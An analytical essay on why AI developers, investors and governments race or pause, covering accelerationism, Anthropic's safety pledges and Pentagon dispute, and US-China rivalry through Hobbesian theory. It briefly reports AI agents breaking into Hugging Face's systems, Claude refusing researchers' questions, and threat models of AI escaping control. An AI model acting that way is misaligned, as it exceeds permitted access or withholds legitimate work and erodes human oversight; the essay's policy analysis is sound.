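An investor who expects AI to make him rich and also believes it will save the world has two reasons to do the same things. Let r be the extra profit he makes by racing instead of pausing, and k the dollar value he places on speed for its own sake. He races whenever r + k is above zero. If racing brings him an extra $2 billion, his racing shows only that k is above −$2 billion, so he may value speed for its own sake, be indifferent to it, or have some misgivings about it.

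When r is negative, we can learn from his choices how much he values speed. If a pause would make him $2 billion richer and he races anyway, he values speed at more than $2 billion, and if he takes the pause, he values it at less. A pause might be profitable if, for example, a government halted the training of new models but let companies go on selling the ones they have. The leading companies would save the enormous cost of training and face no new competitors. An investor who cared only about money might welcome this, but a committed accelerationist would fight it.

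Racing at a loss would be just as revealing, but only if the company didn't expect to recover the loss. AI companies often lose money for years because they expect profits later, which is ordinary investment. Better evidence would be an investor who sold his AI shares and kept funding the cause, or a company that gave away a valuable discovery because keeping it secret would delay progress.

Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to strict rules fits its financial interests, at least in part. Rules that keep out newcomers could help OpenAI, in which the firm has a stake, but it also owns shares in many of the newcomers. Verdon's interests line up with his beliefs too, because he founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware.

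### "We just think the risk is small"

Most accelerationists would reject the question of what they value above human survival, because they don't expect to have to choose. The first participant in *What is up with e/acc* considers a rogue AI so unlikely that AI would save far more lives than it might take. On this account, accelerationists are the optimists in the earlier comparison of developers, who share other people's values but disagree about the odds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) likewise sorts experts by what they predict rather than by what they want. One group predicts that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, another that humanity will lose control of it, and the third that AI will replace many workers without overturning the world order.

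The reply is plausible for the welfare version, and the natural test is whether accelerationists change their minds when the evidence changes. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, and the tech right still opposed a slowdown two months later. That doesn't prove bad faith. Someone who began with a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction and raised that estimate tenfold after the break-in would now be at about 1 per cent, which on Riggs's figures barely justifies a year's delay. It would be stronger evidence of bad faith if they couldn't name any event that would change their minds. This defence doesn't work for the duty and succession versions, because the duty version may hold at any level of risk and the succession version regards some of the feared outcomes as acceptable.

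Accelerationists counter that safety advocates are the ones with a religion. Africanews reports that Andreessen's allies speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult". Leading the Future's spokesman has warned of "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Accelerationists also say that safety advocates are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

These accusations imply different motives, since members of a cult act on faith and a front acts for profit. Both could be true of different people, much as Hobbes thought that ambitious preachers had led sincere congregations into rebellion. Andreessen made this point in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers for the money. The comparison also fits his own side, since Verdon's notes call for "faith in the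 dynamical adaptation process", and investors who have never read them profit when other people share that faith.

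## Safety-driven convictions

Andreessen aimed his comparison with Prohibition at people who want to slow AI down because they think it could kill everyone. Many of them believe that preventing this matters more than any company's profit or position. A company that really put this first would have an enmity of zero in the race model, because it would be just as happy for a careful rival to build safe AI. Yet people who said they held this conviction founded two of the leading competitors.

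### Founding a rival for safety's sake

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December, and the email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. This amounts to a promise of zero enmity towards careful rivals, although OpenAI decides which rivals are careful enough.

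Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI and left because they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left to start another competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defends this approach to safety. He thinks the danger depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds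 up the whole field.

Whether a careful newcomer makes the world safer depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose a careless developer with no competitors would build the first very powerful AI with a 30 per cent risk of disaster. A newcomer then enters with an even chance of building it first, and a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it does.

| The careless developer's response | Its own risk | Overall risk |
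|---|---|---|
| It copies some of the newcomer's precautions | 20% | 17.5% |
| It changes nothing | 30% | 22.5% |
| It cuts some corners to keep up | 40% | 27.5% |
| It cuts many corners to keep up | 50% | 32.5% |

The newcomer does harm only if it raises its rival's risk above 45 per cent. But this assumes that the newcomer is twice as safe, and that a faster race doesn't make it careless too. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and that its "top" is still woefully inadequate. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but, as thezvi points out, he doesn't explain how the company would find this out.

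### The board that fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid" with them. The board controlled the company, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Sutskever was one of the four. The others, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders who held no stake in OpenAI.

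Employees and Microsoft had a great deal to lose. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", a remark the New York Times attributed to Toner. Sutskever changed sides and signed too. By the night of 21 November, Altman had agreed to return, and Toner and McCauley were set to leave the board.

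Toner's reported remark follows from a duty to humanity, though it shocked people who thought of OpenAI as an ordinary company. If a company endangers everyone, closing it may fulfil its mission. But the threatened walkout would have made sacrificing the company pointless, because the same people would have gone on building the same systems at Microsoft, without a non-profit board above them. Lloyd's zealots may not rebel when they expect to fail, and directors who cared only about safety would have had the same reason to give in. Their retreat is therefore weak evidence about how strong their convictions were.

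It isn't clear that fear of catastrophe led to the firing. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, attributed it in 2024 to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later complained that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The two explanations overlap, because directors can't oversee a chief executive's safety work if they can't trust what he tells them.

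### A pledge dropped and a contract lost

Anthropic's convictions came under pressure twice in early 2026, and it gave way only once.

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. It pledged to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. But it turned some of the more demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it will follow if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

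Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: tests for dangerous capabilities were producing ambiguous results, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

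Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it could force a very costly pause. Hobbes would have recognized this difficulty, because the pledge gave the company an interest in how a factual question was answered.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, Anthropic moved from pausing whatever its rivals do to pausing only if they do too, a position that requires much less fear of disaster. But this change does not show that Anthropic's fear had shrunk. A footnote in the old policy had already let it lower its safeguards if competitors weren't taking equivalent precautions, and Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever pause. A team that cares only about safety may also refuse to stop if it thinks its rivals are careless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified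 that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

The second conflict was with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop these conditions. On 3 March 2026, a week after the pause pledge disappeared, the department declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws and barred its products from defence contracts.

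Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking out, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges also decided that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. They relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. By mid-November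 Anthropic had challenged this ruling, but contractors who used Claude in government work still faced legal risk.

The contract was a small loss for Anthropic. The company raised $81.3 billion, over 400 times the contract's value, when it first sold shares to the public in November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Losing defence contractors as customers could cost far more than losing the contract, and Anthropic couldn't have known in March how the dispute would end. Its stand may also have attracted staff and customers who admired it. Still, the company could probably have avoided the designation by accepting the department's terms, and it refused them both before the threat and after the government carried it out.

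Anthropic treated its limits on military use much like rules for its own conduct. Its refusal couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying a less restricted model elsewhere, just as a believer who refuses to deny Christ may not stop anyone else from denying him. But Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and remain a leading developer, whereas it might have lost that position if it had kept its pledge to pause. The limits also concern surveillance and weapons more than human extinction, so the refusal is better evidence that the company has moral convictions than that it puts preventing catastrophe first.

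### Pacing the frontier

An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI soon did the same, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with Amodei and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

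When three competitors agree that their industry should slow down, it is natural to look for what they might gain.

*Liability* is one possible explanation, but Amodei's proposals fit it badly. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and a company that called for caution might look less negligent in court. But in his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei says that following AI regulations shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. A company looking for legal protection would ask for the opposite, although Anthropic risks little by taking this position until Congress acts.

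Federal investigations of the leading companies gave them another reason to look responsible. This may help explain why Altman agreed so quickly, but it does less to explain why Amodei asked for so much oversight.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which began trading on 19 November, less than ten weeks after the essay. Warning that its product might be catastrophic was an unusual way to attract investors, but it needn't have hurt the sale, because a reputation for caution could reassure business customers and regulators.

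An *advantage over smaller rivals* is harder to dismiss. If audits and tests cost each company $100 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $500 million. A slower pace may also help the leader stay ahead. Musk's endorsement doesn't refute this, because a company that is behind could catch up during a slowdown if the leaders slow down more than it does.

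On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay put about half of it at risk.

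Investors seemed to welcome the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened. That is roughly $90 billion at the valuation of around $1.3 trillion given in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Something else may have caused the rise, such as an unconfirmed rumour that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Amodei also couldn't have been sure beforehand how investors would react. But if investors reward caution, a company that cares only about its share price would be cautious too, so the delay is weak evidence of conviction.

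Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Under the rules it set for itself, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. This fits a company that worries about both catastrophe and falling behind.

The slower pace Amodei has suggested would still be 50% faster than before. Los Angeles Times reports that he compared recent progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now go at 200, and suggested driving at 90 for now. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to thezvi, the promise to outside evaluators has been only partly kept because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

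### People who paid for their convictions

Amodei wrote his September essay in response to one of his employees. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That would have been in early November, shortly before Anthropic's record share sale.

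Coxon probably made a real sacrifice, though nobody has reported how much he gave up and he still holds shares in OpenAI. His post drew over 115 million views, which may be worth something to him, and a person who thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030 has less use for money. But even if he put the chance of that at 30 per cent, what he gave up would keep 70 per cent of its expected value. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that he feared what competition would make it do later.

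Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for making superintelligence safe. His salary gives him a reason to stay, but like Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, he may also stay because he thinks his work reduces the danger. If his work lowered the risk of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average. He and Coxon may differ only over whether someone inside a company in the AI race can do any good.

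Others have protested from outside the companies. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike at Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same at Google DeepMind's London office, Trazzi for about one week and Sheremet for about two. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise to stop building more powerful models if the other leading companies did too, a weaker commitment than Anthropic's old pledge. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered at its headquarters to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI lab.

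A hunger strike comes closer than a resignation to Lloyd's idea of a transcendent interest, because the striker risks physical harm. But all three men stopped before starving to death, so they didn't show that they would die for the cause. They may have thought their deaths would achieve nothing.

Violence has been rare. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who they said had written about the danger AI poses to humanity. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, condemned the attack. A few months earlier, another protest group, Stop AI, had warned the police about one of its members after he renounced non-violence.

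The movement's rejection of violence may indicate how its members rank their values. Someone who put preventing extinction strictly above every other value would have to consider any act, including murder, that seemed to lower the risk at all. Safety groups reject such acts, either on principle or because they believe violence would discredit them and so raise the risk. If they reject violence on principle, they put a constraint on their own conduct above preventing extinction.

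### Firms and the people inside them

A model that assumes AI companies seek only profit and position would have predicted Altman's return and the end of the pause pledge. It would not have predicted his removal, because three of the four directors who voted for it had no financial stake in OpenAI. It would probably not have predicted Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon either, unless the modeller had assigned a very high value to the company's reputation in advance. The six-week delay is consistent with both fear of catastrophe and a desire to please shareholders.

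The model works less well for individuals. It doesn't explain why Coxon left when he did, or why anyone would go on hunger strike outside an office. It also leaves out how such people affect competition. A firm that drives out its most worried employees may face a new rival, as OpenAI did in 2021.

An organization can usually replace someone who refuses to go along, so a conviction governs a company only while the people who hold it are hard to replace. Training at Anthropic didn't depend on Coxon, and OpenAI's staff could force out directors who opposed them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh the public good against its shareholders' interests, but not to put safety first. Since November, its leaders have had many more shareholders to answer to.

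## Civilizational convictions

Anthropic's leaders have a second reason for staying at the front of the AI race, which is to keep the Chinese Communist Party from winning it. Many politicians, investors and defence contractors share this aim without sharing the company's fears about AI. They care most about which nation or way of life wins.

### Why the free world must win

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series whose chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that "the United States must win" the race to superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence would bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour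 ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also argues that a dictator with that lead could police his own people with obedient robots and never lose power.

He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can find and correct their mistakes. He doesn't claim that American values are the right ones. His argument is a good reason to fear a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, but it isn't a reason to prefer human extinction to defeat, because nobody could correct extinction either.

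Aschenbrenner also wants a lead partly so that the United States can use some of it to work on safety. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months to make its AI safe, which a two-month lead would not allow. Once American victory was certain, he would have the United States offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He would not propose this if his main aim were to destroy the Chinese system.

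His plan requires China to wait while it loses the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that China would do so, as they explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home, in which case the free world would lose even though the United States had won the race.

Amodei holds a similar view. In 2024 he hoped that democracies could turn their lead in AI into an "eternal 1991", a phrase that Amadori and colleagues quote. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes the leverage he had in mind as "robust military superiority" and an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the democratic coalition. By early 2026, he was calling it an "existential imperative" to stop the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead.

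Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* attacks this last essay for confusing autocracy with aggression. How a government treats its own people doesn't tell us whether it threatens others, and the article argues that the United States has the worse record of attacking other countries. But both countries built their records in a world where other powers could resist them, so those records are a poor guide to how either would behave if a superintelligence made it unstoppable.

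Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turns Amodei's view into policy proposals. It recommends tighter controls on chip exports, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and supports safety talks with Chinese experts. It also objects to the word "race", because the competition has no finish line at which one side conclusively wins. Critics of the race make the same point in *Lawfare* to argue against winning at all costs. If there is no finish line, a country that falls behind may be able to catch up later, so risking extinction to stay ahead is much harder to justify.

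*The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of the software company Palantir, appeals more to duty than to danger. Karp and Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley has wasted its talent on trivial consumer apps. They argue that engineers have a duty to help defend their country, including by building AI weapons, and that the West needs to recover beliefs worth defending. This argument benefits Palantir, which sells software to armies. But a duty of this kind could also be what Lloyd calls a moral interest, and some people would put it above their lives.

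American officials have used similar language. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the AI race. Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

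Official Chinese statements are ambitious too, but they say less about defeating a rival. In 2017, China's State Council set out to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. We would expect a country facing American export controls to say this, so it doesn't tell us much about what Chinese leaders want.

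### Better dead than red

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and compare such reasoning to the slogan "Better dead than Red". If two powers each ran an independent risk of 10 per cent, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 per cent.

They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as large. Hendrycks and colleagues place this discussion after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when there was less pressure to hurry. But Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest*, dates the worry to 1942, when he had good reason to fear a German bomb. He thought it would be better to accept slavery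 under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. So even people facing a monstrous enemy don't have to conclude that death is better than defeat.

Other leaders have accepted much higher risks. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

Civilizational convictions are the clearest candidate for a transcendent interest in the AI race because people already die for their countries. Lloyd's examples include ordinary volunteers for military service. Governments routinely ask soldiers to put their country first, and many do, whereas an accelerationist may never have to risk his life for progress and a safety advocate mostly wants people to stay alive. Civilizational convictions also involve a specific enemy, so they lead directly to high enmity in the race model.

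But a soldier who dies for her country expects it to outlive her, and it wouldn't if AI killed everyone. Suppose she values her nation's freedom most and the lives of its people second. Defeat and extinction would both end that freedom, but people would survive a defeat, and their descendants might one day be free again. She would prefer defeat to extinction, even though she would give up her own life to prevent either. Only someone who thinks a world under tyranny is worse than an empty one, or who hates the rival enough, would prefer extinction.

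She is still dangerous in a race. If she considers defeat almost as bad as extinction, she will accept almost any risk of extinction to avoid certain defeat. She might take a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone if no other option could leave her country free.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that could restrain even people like her. Each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to giving one side control of the world. Saboteurs could corrupt the training data, hack the cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Threats of death don't deter someone who would die for victory, but sabotage takes away her hope of winning. Lloyd's zealots might not act if they expect to achieve nothing.

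But the threat has to be credible. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research. They add that this could change if one side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

### Racing as national self-interest

Someone can favour racing without any civilizational conviction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a country races if its actions on advanced AI are "primarily driven" by the goal of getting to AGI before others. They define *AGI Racing* as the view that this is in the country's own interest, and find four assumptions behind it:

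1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will be able to dominate them.
3. National security and prosperity depend on who gains that power.
4. Other countries are racing or probably will.

Given these assumptions, the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit. AI might escape human control, or its owner might use it to seize power. A rival might start a war to prevent either. Society might collapse under a series of disruptions, or gradually hand over power to machines that each do what their users want. These risks rest on different assumptions, so disproving one would not rule out most of the others. If each of the five had an independent 3 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14 per cent.

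They also doubt that getting to AGI first would bring complete domination, and think cooperation could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. They concede that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible because a country's own behaviour affects what its rivals do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the view that a country has a *moral* duty to race, saying that their arguments against racing defeat it too. They dismiss it too quickly, because some people think defeat is worse than death. More evidence that racing could be deadly may not persuade these people, but they should still care whether racing would prevent the defeat they fear.

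Suppose an American official cares only about preventing Chinese domination. He puts the chance of it at 30 per cent if both countries race, 50 per cent if only China does, and zero if neither does. He also thinks China will certainly race if the United States does. If the United States holds back and the chance that China races anyway is q, the chance of Chinese domination is 0.5q. This is below 30 per cent whenever q is below 60 per cent, so in that case he should favour holding back, even though he gives no weight to the risk of extinction.

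### Whether China is racing

As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw no clear evidence in China's public statements and actions that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. A hidden programme would not show up in public statements, but the largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and a country trying to win might need many of them.

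On the other side, Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military uses commercial AI models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had made AGI its primary objective. This evidence shows that China wants to be strong in AI and that Alibaba has much the same ambitions as leading American companies, but not that the government is willing to give up safety to build superintelligence first.

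Aschenbrenner might agree. In 2024 he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to AGI, which implies that it hadn't yet. He wanted the United States to assume that it would. Given the figures above, racing is the right choice for an official who makes this assumption and cares only about victory, but racing also makes the assumption more likely to come true.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance, goes further. He calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance a fiction and says it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He finds it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he objects to describing China as already racing towards that point.

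The story benefits many of the people who tell it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes technology companies repeating it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Wang, who co-wrote the warning about "Better dead than Red", also told it. OpenAI has argued that certain copyright rules would hurt America's chances against China, and supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand".

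A claim can serve the interests of the people making it and still be true. Arms manufacturers exaggerated some Soviet weapons programmes during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union did have thousands of nuclear warheads. To judge whether people believe such a claim, it is more revealing to see whether they keep making it when it would cost them money. A company that cites competition with China to oppose copyright rules should also, if it is sincere, accept expensive security against Chinese spies and support limits on its own sales to China.

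### Chips, staff and talks

Selling advanced chips to China is the best available test of whether the US government will trade victory in the AI race for money. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. Rendall and colleagues cite this decision as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently tried to race.

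Suppose the sales bring the United States $10 billion, and officials believe they raise China's chance of winning by one percentage point. Officials who approve the sales on these terms value preventing a Chinese victory at no more than $1 trillion. That is about 3 per cent of annual US output, which is a very low value to place on the survival of the free world.

But the officials may believe that the sales make a Chinese victory less likely. Supporters argue that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will depend on them, and that China's own chip industry will grow more slowly as a result. If the officials believe this, the government isn't giving up anything it values. Anthropic disputes the forecast. It cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of American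 chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy those chips, but the executive had no obvious reason to help Anthropic.

The government has also taken avoidable risks with its lead. In early 2025, its cost-cutting office tried to dismiss all federal employees who were still on probation, and Rendall and colleagues report that these included most of the government's AI staff. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American AI companies protected their most important secrets so badly that China could easily steal them. A government that put winning the race first would probably have kept its experts and made sure the companies' secrets were guarded. Carelessness could explain both failures, but it would also suggest that winning was not the government's highest priority.

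The best-known advocates have benefited from their cause rather than sacrificed for it. Aschenbrenner went on to start an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. He may believe everything he wrote, but his investments don't show whether he does.

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest evidence that a government would hold firm under threat of death, though AI wasn't at stake. Kennedy risked nuclear war, but he also made a deal. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in exchange for a public American promise not to invade and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

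In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Talking requires little of either government and is consistent with wanting to win. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both favour talking to China from a position of strength. The dialogue would be evidence against a transcendent interest in victory if the United States accepted a limit that reduced its chance of winning, such as a cap on the computing power it uses to train a model. If it offered only to exchange information about accidents, it would not have to give up any of its lead.

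### How a slogan can bind its users

So far, the US government talks about victory as if it were sacred but doesn't act that way. It might still come to, even if the people who first used the slogans didn't believe them. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of being in one. Talk can lead to a real race in several ways.

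American talk of dominance could make China more likely to race. Suppose it raises the chance from 20 to 70 per cent. An official who cares only about preventing Chinese domination should have held back before, but now he should race. *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses Leopold Aschenbrenner of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, arguing that describing AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

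Institutions can also keep a slogan in use. The AI Now Institute traces how the idea of a race with China grew from an occasional talking point into a settled position, with joint projects between government, the military and technology companies. Once an agency has a budget for winning the race, its staff have jobs to defend. Some recruits will also believe in the mission, even if the agency's founders didn't, much as Hobbes thought ambitious preachers had won sincere followers.

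A politician's own promises can also keep him from making a deal. Suppose a deal with China would be worth 3 to a president, but after years of saying that America must win, he would lose c in public support by signing it. At c = 1 he signs, and at c = 5 he refuses, as a true believer would. Unlike a true believer, he would still take the deal if nobody found out. Kennedy secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey but wouldn't make that promise publicly, which suggests that he was protecting his reputation on that point.

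Secret concessions would therefore be good evidence that an American president was constrained by his own public statements and didn't hold the conviction himself. Historians usually learn about such concessions decades later, too late to help anyone negotiating now. A change of government offers a quicker test. If a new president who had never promised to win the race kept refusing a deal that served the country's other interests, the old president's fear of embarrassment couldn't explain the refusal. The new president might share the conviction, or might fear voters and officials who had come to share it. Pollsters could help separate these explanations by asking voters whether they would punish a president for signing.

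The order of events also matters. If Chinese spending on superintelligence jumped after American officials began promising dominance, and Chinese planning documents cited those promises, that would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. If the spending began earlier and in secret, Aschenbrenner would have been right to expect a race whatever Americans said.

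## Hobbes's remedy: redescribing what people already value

A believer who won't obey a king out of fear may still obey him if she comes to think her faith requires it. Redescription, the remedy Lloyd finds in *Leviathan*, is meant to persuade her that it does.

### Arguing from the other side's premises

Lloyd explained the method to Marshall using a modern dispute. One person says abortion should be illegal because it kills the innocent, which the Bible forbids. The other replies that women can't be equal without control over reproduction. That may be a good argument, but it gives the first person no reason that she recognizes. Someone who had learned from Hobbes might instead argue from the Bible that it doesn't forbid all killing of innocent people, that it doesn't regard a fetus as a person, or that the passages she relies on aren't from canonical books. If one of these arguments is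 sound, she has to take it seriously, because she already accepts the Bible's authority.

People with different priorities need different arguments for obedience. A parent who mainly wants to raise her children safely can see that obedience keeps the country safe. Someone who mainly wants salvation needs to hear that God requires obedience, and someone who cares about fairness can consider that she expects others to obey. Lloyd calls this a "confluence of reasons" in a passage that Venezia quotes. The arguments also support one another. A believer won't act on the argument from safety until she is sure her religion allows it, and an unbeliever will want to know that his neighbours' religion won't start another war.

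Hobbes needed an account of religious duty that every sect could accept without being able to use it against the government. He couldn't adopt one sect's account, because the others would have resisted it. He also couldn't exempt each sect from any law it thought sinful.

### The duty to God

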